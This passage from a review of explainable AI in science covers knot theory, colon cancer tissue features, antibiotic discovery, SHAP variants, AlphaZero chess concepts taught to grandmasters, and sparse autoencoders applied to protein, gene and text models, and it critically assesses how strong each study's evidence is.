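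All three describe a tube around the knot. One loop, the meridian, circles the tube like a ring on a finger, and another, the longitude, runs along the knot. The meridian's size and direction make up a complex number, μ, which counts as two inputs, and the longitude's length, λ, is the third. The mathematicians combined them into a quantity that they named the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K)=\operatorname{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

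Re means the real part of a complex number. With the made-up values λ = 8 and μ = 1 + *i*, λ/μ is 4 − 4*i*, so the slope is 4. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope, which is 2 in this example. A simple linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the network that used a dozen numbers.

The researchers then conjectured that twice the signature, σ, never strays far from the slope, with the permitted gap depending on the volume of the space around the knot:

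$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\text{vol}(K)+c_2$$

The conjecture was false, although several large data sets, sampled in different ways, supported it. The researchers found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they built from braids of a special form.

To repair the conjecture, they used the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. It was one of the next inputs in the ranking, so the explanation helped here too. They could then prove that for some constant *c*, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

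$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

The two sides of the relation may differ more when the space is narrower. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) gives the full proof and applies the result to other problems about knots.

### Whether the mathematicians needed a neural network

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, counts eleven steps in the knot project and finds that only two used machine learning. He thinks ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. The problem had a dozen inputs, of which three mattered, and millions of examples, so he sees no reason to choose a network with 200,000 weights. He also notes that everyone involved had an incentive to exaggerate the network's role, because that role made the work famous.

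Davis is probably right about the choice of tool, though he does not report trying the alternative. His objection does less to weaken the case for explanations, because the mathematicians would have needed to find out which inputs the relation depended on, whichever method they used to detect it. The ranking gave them only that information. They invented the slope, looked for the counterexamples and wrote the proof themselves.

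Explanations contributed more to the other result that Davies and colleagues describe, which concerns ways of reordering a list. Mathematicians can associate a pair of orderings with a short polynomial and a graph that may have hundreds of thousands of points. According to a conjecture from about 40 years earlier, the graph determines the polynomial. The researchers trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph and used attributions to find the parts of the graph that mattered most to its predictions. Connections that swap the first or last item in the list with another item were unusually common in those parts, although the network had no labels identifying these connections.

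This clue led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph in two, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from the parts. Davis accepts that conventional statistics could not have replaced the network here and that the mathematicians had not anticipated the clue. But a graph can often be split in several ways, and he points out that they had proved the formula for only one of these splits and had no method for finding it. They conjectured that any such split would work, and a computer check of about three million graphs found no exception. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, given that the earlier conjecture about knots was false.

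### Tumour cells next to fat

Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue, already use several features of a colon tumour to estimate how dangerous it is. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a system on images of tumour tissue to predict death from the disease, without specifying which features it should use. The 3,652 patients in the development data had stage II or III cancer.

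The system predicted death within five years with an AUC of 0.70 for new patients from the same years as the development data and 0.69 for new patients from later years. This is only moderately accurate, but adding the system's score to nine known factors, such as age and tumour grade, raised their combined AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second. Known factors explained only 18% of the variation in the system's scores, so it had apparently learned something beyond them.

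To find out what, the researchers sorted small patches of tissue into 200 groups, using another network that judges how alike two images are. The amounts of each group in a patient's tissue explained 73% of the variation in the system's scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Three pathologists then described the ten most informative groups. The group most strongly linked to high risk, which the researchers called the tumour-adipose feature, showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat.

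The groups came from a different network, so this explanation imitates the system's scores without showing how it calculates them. Rudin's warning about imitations applies but matters less for discovery because the researchers could test the feature directly. The amount of that feature in the tissue alone had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, nearly as good as the whole system. Another of the ten groups consisted largely of out-of-focus patches, which were associated with lower risk. That association is a reason to check for problems with the images before drawing conclusions about cancer.

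### Teaching the feature to pathologists

A program had measured the amount of the feature, so it was still unclear whether people could use it. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues asked two pathologists to learn the feature from example images. The pathologists then examined tissue from 258 patients at an Italian hospital under ordinary microscopes, without knowing which patients had died.

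They gave the same score on a four-point scale in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of cases, a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 to 1). L'Imperio and colleagues report that agreement on some established signs of risk is lower.

The table compares the death rates of patients with and without the feature, adjusted for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 2 would mean that patients with the feature died at twice the rate of those without it.

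| Tumour cells next to fat | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 (comparison group) | |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46 to 1.78 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23 to 2.85 |

Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). The result held after further adjustment for age, tumour grade and other factors. L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as depending on how much of the feature is present, but the estimates show no increase in risk until the feature is widespread. The two middle groups are too small to establish whether the risk rises gradually.

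The study also looked at deaths from the cancer itself, of which there were only 36. When the pathologists classed the feature as present or absent, counting it as absent if it appeared in only one place, the hazard ratio for these deaths was 1.86, but the confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62.

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes its study as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The study shows that pathologists could learn the feature. Because they used microscopes, the pattern is unlikely to have come from the way a scanner recorded the images.

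### Whether the feature was new

Pathologists had meanwhile noticed much the same thing by eye. They described areas where tumour cells touch fat cells with no other tissue in between, and called them SARIFA. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that the two features were identified independently and are strikingly similar. So the explanation led to a pattern that was new to the researchers, but that attentive people could find without a model.

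The coincidence also makes the finding more credible, because a flaw in the network would not have affected pathologists who never used it. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled the evidence on the version that the pathologists discovered.

| Outcome | Groups of patients | Patients | Pooled hazard ratio | 95% interval |
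|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from the cancer | 7 | 5,932 | 1.77 | 1.55 to 2.01 |
| Death from any cause | 5 | 4,545 | 1.53 | 1.39 to 1.68 |

The results were consistent between groups, and the two newest studies, both from 2025, contributed more than 3,000 patients. However, Reitsam was a lead author of three of the six studies, and all six were retrospective. The definitions also differ. One spot of contact is enough to count as SARIFA, but in the Italian study a single spot made no detectable difference. The meta-analysis therefore supports the general idea that contact with fat is a bad sign, but it does not replicate the pathologists' scoring of the tumour-adipose feature.

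*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* reports that, in more than 4,000 patients from four international groups, tumours that deep learning had rated high-risk were more often in direct contact with fat. These tumours also more often had several established danger signs, such as spread to the lymph nodes, so the contact with fat may account for only part of the rating.

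Researchers have also tried the approach on other outcomes. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that machine-learned tissue features were associated with spread to the lymph nodes in patients from elsewhere, even after adjustment for known factors.

### A class of antibiotics

Chemists can use a model's predictions without explaining them. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* describes how a team screened 7,500 molecules against a drug-resistant bacterium, trained a network on the results and used its predictions to find the antibiotic abaucin.

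In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong and colleagues wanted to find a class of antibiotics instead of a single molecule. New classes are valuable because bacteria are becoming resistant to existing ones, and *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* notes that few new classes have appeared in the past 40 years.

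The team measured how 39,312 compounds affected bacteria and human cells. It trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and used them to make predictions for 12,076,365 other compounds. For the most promising molecules, it then searched for the part of each structure that accounted for the high prediction. Chemists could have used a ranking alone to choose which molecules to buy, but a shared substructure also suggested which molecules to group together and which part to keep when designing variants.

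Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* tended to belong to the classes identified from the explanations, and one class also reduced infections in mice. These experiments are much stronger evidence than an association in old records, because the researchers applied the compounds and observed the effect. They show that the compounds work, but not that the highlighted substructure is the reason. Chemists would have to compare molecules that differ only in that substructure to establish that.

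### Redrawn eyes and faces

A subtle difference between two images may be harder to name than a substructure. The audit of skin cancer systems solved this by redrawing photographs and asking dermatologists what had changed. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method to look for signals that experts did not know about. The generator altered one visual attribute at a time in pictures of eyes and chests, and a panel of experts from several fields considered what each attribute might mean.

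Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others were differences between men's and women's retinas that the researchers had not found in earlier literature. But a model that predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye had also learned to respond to eye make-up. Women are more likely than men to wear make-up and to have low haemoglobin, so the two were correlated even though make-up does not affect the blood. The redrawn images made the make-up visible, but only people could recognise that it was irrelevant. People must also judge the more plausible attributes, which remain hypotheses until somebody tests them on patients.

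Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) applied the procedure to economics in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decided whom to jail before trial. An algorithm given only the defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions.

That prediction did not show what in the face mattered, so the researchers generated pairs of faces that looked alike but received different predictions, and asked people to describe the difference. Their answers suggested that judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that neither demographic differences nor earlier psychological research explains these patterns.

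To test the idea without the algorithm, Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate real mug shots for each quality and compared the ratings with the judges' decisions. The ratings helped predict who went to jail. This does not show that judges respond to grooming, because a defendant who looks unkempt may have been living on the street, and the judge may have been responding to the lack of a fixed address. Researchers could test this by showing judges identical case files with differently groomed photographs of the same person. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe producing hypotheses as a largely "pre-scientific" stage of science, and their method is most convincing as a way to improve that stage.

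### True to the model or true to the data

Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes the model, which may rely on a pattern that predicts an outcome without causing it. The pneumonia model's asthma pattern, for example, reflected prompt treatment. Contact with fat raises a similar question, because a colon tumour usually has to grow deep into the bowel wall before it reaches fat. Depth could therefore cause both the contact and the deaths, a problem called confounding. Researchers can adjust for the tumour's stage, as L’Imperio and colleagues did, but stage is only a rough measure of how far a tumour has grown.

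Correlated features cause another problem. If two genes are usually active together, a model can use either one, as with systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and its explanation may leave out the one that matters. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the explanation depends on how SHAP fills in missing features. The observational version uses values typical of similar patients, and the interventional version uses values from all patients. Here "interventional" refers to changing the model's inputs, not to treating patients.

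Suppose the activity levels of genes A and B each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A model predicts the response to a drug as 2 × B and does not use A. For a patient with a value of 1 for both genes, the predicted response is 2.

In the observational version, if we know only A, we expect B to be 0.9 and therefore the prediction to be 1.8. If A comes first, it adds 1.8 and B adds 0.2. If B comes first, it adds 2 and A adds nothing. Each score is the average of what that input adds in the two orders.

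| Version of SHAP | Score for gene A | Score for gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 2 |
| Observational | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The interventional scores correctly reflect that the model does not use gene A. But if A causes the drug response and B is only correlated with it, a biologist who relied on these scores would never test A. A biologist who relied on the observational scores would test both genes, even if B were the cause and A were irrelevant. Neither type of score can identify the cause, because the data and the model, and therefore the scores, are the same in both cases.

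Chen and colleagues tested this on gene measurements from patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and calculated an artificial drug response from them, so they knew which genes determined the response. Then they trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Rankings by observational SHAP contained more of the 40 genes than rankings by interventional SHAP. Replacing the lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also improved the interventional ranking.

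The interventional version worked better for rejected loan applicants. Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with interventional scores, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not change its prediction. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends the interventional version for explaining a model and the observational one for exploring the data. It adds that the interventional version may require running the model on combinations of values that rarely occur in the training data, where its outputs are less reliable.

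If retraining the model, or training a different type, changes which feature comes top, the whole correlated group should go forward for testing.

### Tests for a discovered pattern

The tests below run from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it helps to rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New data from the same source | Chance | The source may have its own quirks |
| New data from elsewhere | Local quirks | The same confounding may exist everywhere |
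| Blinded human scoring of new cases | A pattern that only the model can detect, or that people see because they know the outcome | Confounding |
| Intervention | Confounding | The effect may differ in other conditions |
| Proof | Any exception | Nothing, if the proof is correct |

New data matter because explanations produce so many candidate patterns. If none of the 200 groups of tissue patches were related to survival, about ten would still pass the usual test for statistical significance (P < 0.05) by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the hypothesis before they look at the new data, which should include cases where the hypothesis is most likely to fail. The first knot conjecture held for millions of ordinary examples but failed on knots designed to break it.

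Blinded scoring is useful because scorers have to recognise the pattern for themselves. If the Italian pathologists had known which patients had died, they might have looked harder for fat next to those patients' tumours. But blinding cannot remove confounding. If people had scored eye make-up without knowing anyone's haemoglobin, the two would still have been associated.

In an intervention, researchers change the supposed cause and see whether the outcome changes, preferably choosing at random which cases to change. Redrawing an image and running the model again does not count, because it shows only how the model responds. Of these medical and economic discoveries, only the antibiotic has passed such a test. A proof covers every case, including knots that no computer has generated, but it requires exact definitions, and there are none for patients or judges.

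How strong a test researchers need depends on the claim. A pathologist who uses contact between tumour and fat to estimate survival needs evidence from new patients that it predicts survival, whether or not the contact does harm. A company that wants to treat cancer by blocking the contact needs to know that the contact does harm, and could start by growing tumour cells with and without fat cells beside them.

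## Finding new concepts inside a model's internal representations

The mathematicians who studied knots learned a lot from ranking the network's inputs, because the relation they wanted depended on only a few inputs. But a chess program's inputs mostly record which piece stands on which square, and no single input represents a plan such as moving the attack to the other side of the board. If a network has learned such a plan, researchers have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. When the aim is to find concepts that nobody has named, researchers also can't name them in advance, as a concept bottleneck model requires.

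### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network represented many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players do not use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

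They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, which are the numbers output by the network's neurons (one number per neuron). A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a chess position.

Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it rated best and some that it rated worse, and searched for a direction that scored higher along the best one:

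$$\min_v\ \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step }t$$

Here *v* is the list of weights, and *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the best continuation and of a worse one, respectively. The procedure minimises the total size of the weights, which leaves most of them at zero. It must also exclude a list of only zeros, which would meet the condition trivially. If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

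The positions came from AlphaZero's games, at points where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Choosing the best move in these positions probably depended on something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions expressing the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

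The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the directions that the activations covered in each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is rare in the grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still know it and seldom use it.

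### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
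| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, if each concept counts as one observation, the mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

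In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's defences, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of this weakness, it was worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues concede that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles share. The grandmasters received examples of the concepts but no descriptions of them.

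The study had no control group. Having some grandmasters study the same number of randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would have shown whether the concepts mattered or whether any practice with AlphaZero's style would have had the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that studying the solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. They think this is less likely with world champions, who routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

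Schut and colleagues did run this comparison with the student programs. The students learned more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but they also got better at unrelated positions. The selected positions may therefore be good teaching material in general, and the same could be true for grandmasters. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It is good evidence that top players can learn from examples a program selects, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts.

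### How a sparse autoencoder works

The AlphaZero method needs a program that compares good and bad continuations, while a more general method, the sparse autoencoder, needs only a model's activations. *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) traces the idea to work on signals and images in the 1990s. Sparse autoencoders have recently become popular for studying language models.

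A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons, which is called superposition. One neuron then responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher who examined the neurons one by one would find few clear concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the activations in terms of a much larger number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. (Researchers usually call these units "features", but they are not input features.) It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations, *x*, into a value for each unit, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from those values:

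$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W x+c),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

*W*, *c* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each unit *i* has its own direction, *dᵢ*, and its value, *fᵢ*(*x*), sets how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss:

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some versions penalise the number of active units, as in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), and others keep a fixed number of the largest values.

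Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4, and that the autoencoder has three units. (The numbers are invented.)

| Unit | Direction |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) |

The decoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 × A + 4 × B, at a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × C, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder towards using C alone. If C is active for parts of a protein that bind zinc, the autoencoder has isolated a concept that neither neuron shows by itself. But training selects C only because the penalty is lower when fewer units are active, and it is an assumption that the model organises its own knowledge in this way.

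### Giving a unit a meaning

Training an autoencoder produces thousands of units identified only by number. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used several methods to find out what these units represent. They studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The model has six layers of 320 neurons. For each layer, they trained autoencoders with 10,240 units on five million proteins.

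They first compared the units with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked the known parts of proteins. A unit counted as matching a concept, such as a binding site, if its F1 score for that concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| What they examined | Most matches in one layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2's neurons | 46 of 320 | 15 |
| Autoencoder units | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 |
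| Autoencoder units after scrambling ESM-2's weights | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 46 and 2,548 is partly due to having 32 times as many candidates, since the share that matched rose only from 14% to 25%. The increase in the number of concepts is more impressive. The comparison with the scrambled model, which serves the same purpose as scrambling weights in tests of heat maps, makes it unlikely that the matches arose by chance or from the protein sequences alone. But the scrambled model still produced hundreds of units that responded to particular amino acids, so a unit with a clear meaning does not prove that the model has learned anything.

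The scoring was also generous, because a unit counted as finding a whole region if it was active anywhere inside it. One unit responds to only two amino acids in a region hundreds of amino acids long, and this rule raised its recall (the share it found) from 0.011 to 1. The rule is reasonable for units that are more specific than the database, but it means a match does not show where a region begins or ends.

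Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20% of the units. For a sample of 1,200 units, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, information about proteins that activated each unit to different degrees and asked it to describe the pattern. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the unit. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. This check is useful because a description that merely sounded good would lead to poor predictions. However, Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, so a description could pass if it identified the right family of proteins but was wrong about which part of the protein mattered.

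Finally, they changed the values of three units that were active in stretches where the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. Raising these values at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. The units therefore affect the model's predictions, but this kind of experiment, like redrawing an image, provides no information about real proteins.

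### Known biology, missing labels and new claims

Most of the results so far recover known biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares units from HyenaDNA, a model trained on the human genome, with the known binding sites of proteins that control genes. Such comparisons are not discoveries, but they are necessary because a method that can't find known patterns shouldn't be trusted to find new ones.

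*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of 82,525 active units, 52.4% were significantly associated with at least one entry in five biological databases. The other 47.6% could represent new biology, but they could also be noise, quirks of the data or mixtures of known processes. The units captured little about which genes control others, which is often what biologists want to learn.

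Using a model's internal units to fill gaps in a database goes a step further. One of Simon and Zou's units was active at a specific point in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot listed the pattern in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the unit, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the remaining protein has it too. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a family of protein-cutting enzymes. These corrections are immediately useful, and the second database makes them credible, but it also means the information already existed.

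In a third case, a unit was active next to the places where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of the enzymes had its binding sites marked, so Simon and Zou used the unit to suggest sites in the others. These sites would be a new finding, but Simon and Zou say they need further validation. A laboratory could test them by changing the suggested amino acids and measuring whether the enzyme still binds.

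Tests like this are also the natural next step for *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which looked for units associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Some units marked known causes of stability, such as chemical bridges called disulfide bonds. Others marked amino acids that nobody had connected with stability, which the study describes as candidates.

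Biologists would want such a method for finding motifs, the short patterns that give parts of proteins their function. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, finding a motif experimentally is slow, and by 2025 the main database for motifs in complex organisms held only about 350. *Genome-Factory* (2025) includes a sparse autoencoder in a set of tools for genomic models, but calls the autoencoder an initial step and not a fully validated tool for discovery.

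### A proposed blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from early 2026, makes the boldest claim for the method in medicine. Goodfire sells tools for examining AI models, and its customer Prima Mente built the model used in the paper.

The model, Pleiades, reads fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. Prima Mente used it to detect Alzheimer's disease in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in the model's last layer and found that nine units accounted for most of the model's success. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

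They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful when they resampled the original data. They tried a simple model with one weight for each of these 11 on 25 people from a different study, alongside similar models based on other measurements.

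| Measurements used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but with 25 people the intervals overlap so much that it may not be better than methylation. The final model did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. It could also mean that the model learned something particular to the Alzheimer's studies.

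The report acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or merely how the data were collected. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, the DNA might break down differently. A blood test based on fragment length would have to work on many more people from other places before doctors could use it. Goodfire said that validation in larger groups was under way, but no independent team appears to have published a confirmation by October 2026. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). That claim is premature for a result tested on 25 people by the companies involved.

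The autoencoder helped researchers choose what to test. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, so someone could have tried it on Alzheimer's without Pleiades, but there were many other things to try. A method that ranks good candidates near the top saves time, even if each one is simple in hindsight.

### Hypotheses from text

Social scientists have a similar problem with large collections of text, where thousands of differences might explain an outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, such as headlines, and select the units that predict an outcome, such as clicks. A language model then describes each selected unit in words, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis about what attracts clicks.

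On artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answers, the method's F1 score for recovering them was at least 0.06 higher than the alternatives' scores. On real data, Movva and colleagues report that it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as other methods, and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing of recent methods based on language models. They also claim new findings about party differences in speeches to Congress and about what makes people engage with headlines. A significant finding shows only that the words and the outcome are correlated. To test for causation with headlines, a publisher could randomly show each reader one of two versions that differ only in whether they express surprise.

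False findings are an even greater risk here than with the 200 groups of tissue patches, because there are thousands of units to test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore generates many hypotheses and applies formal statistical tests designed for large numbers of them. Its autoencoder is trained on a separate collection of text, so the researcher does not shape the concepts to fit the data being studied.

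### Unstable units, borrowed labels and simpler methods

Two autoencoders can divide the same activations differently. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites work by Leask and colleagues that found no "canonical units of analysis", meaning no single correct set of units. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot. This is a sensible way to recover known biology, but another of the 20 might have been better for finding something new.

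A related problem is absorption, where a unit for a general concept stays inactive in cases covered by a more specific unit. A unit for a large family of enzymes might miss one branch of the family because the autoencoder has a separate unit for that branch. A biologist could then wrongly conclude that the model treats the branch as unrelated to the rest of the family.

Researchers are working on more stable autoencoders, but instability does less harm to discovery than to claims about how a model works. DNA fragment length can be measured without an autoencoder, so if length predicts Alzheimer's in new patients, it doesn't matter whether the nine units would reappear after retraining. Instability matters more when the unit itself is the finding, as with the unnamed units in Geneformer. Simulated data can help because researchers know which variables produced them. Schuster (2024), in *Can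 sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, used such data to examine how well autoencoders recover the true variables and where they fail.

Labels written by another model add a different kind of error. Suppose a unit predicts clicks and a language model describes it as "expresses surprise", but the unit is responding to exclamation marks. The unit does predict clicks, but the hypothesis based on that description is wrong. Researchers can catch this by having people or a program judge new headlines using only the description, then checking whether those judgments predict clicks. Experts can also write the labels, as they did in the nanobody study, but they can't label 82,525 units.

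Simpler methods may also do as well or better. *Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, cites a study in which "even simple baselines" outperformed them and a report by a research team that gave them lower priority after poor results on practical tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply there that these negative results concern acting on known concepts, while the strength of autoencoders is finding unknown ones. For example, someone who wants to detect rude messages can label some examples and train an ordinary classifier, but labelling is impossible without knowing what to look for.

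The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are the best way to find unknown concepts. They need to be compared with other ways of generating hypotheses, such as asking a language model to read the texts and suggest differences. The comparison by Movva and colleagues is favourable to autoencoders, but several of the same researchers also wrote the defence, so a comparison by a team with no stake in the method would be more convincing.
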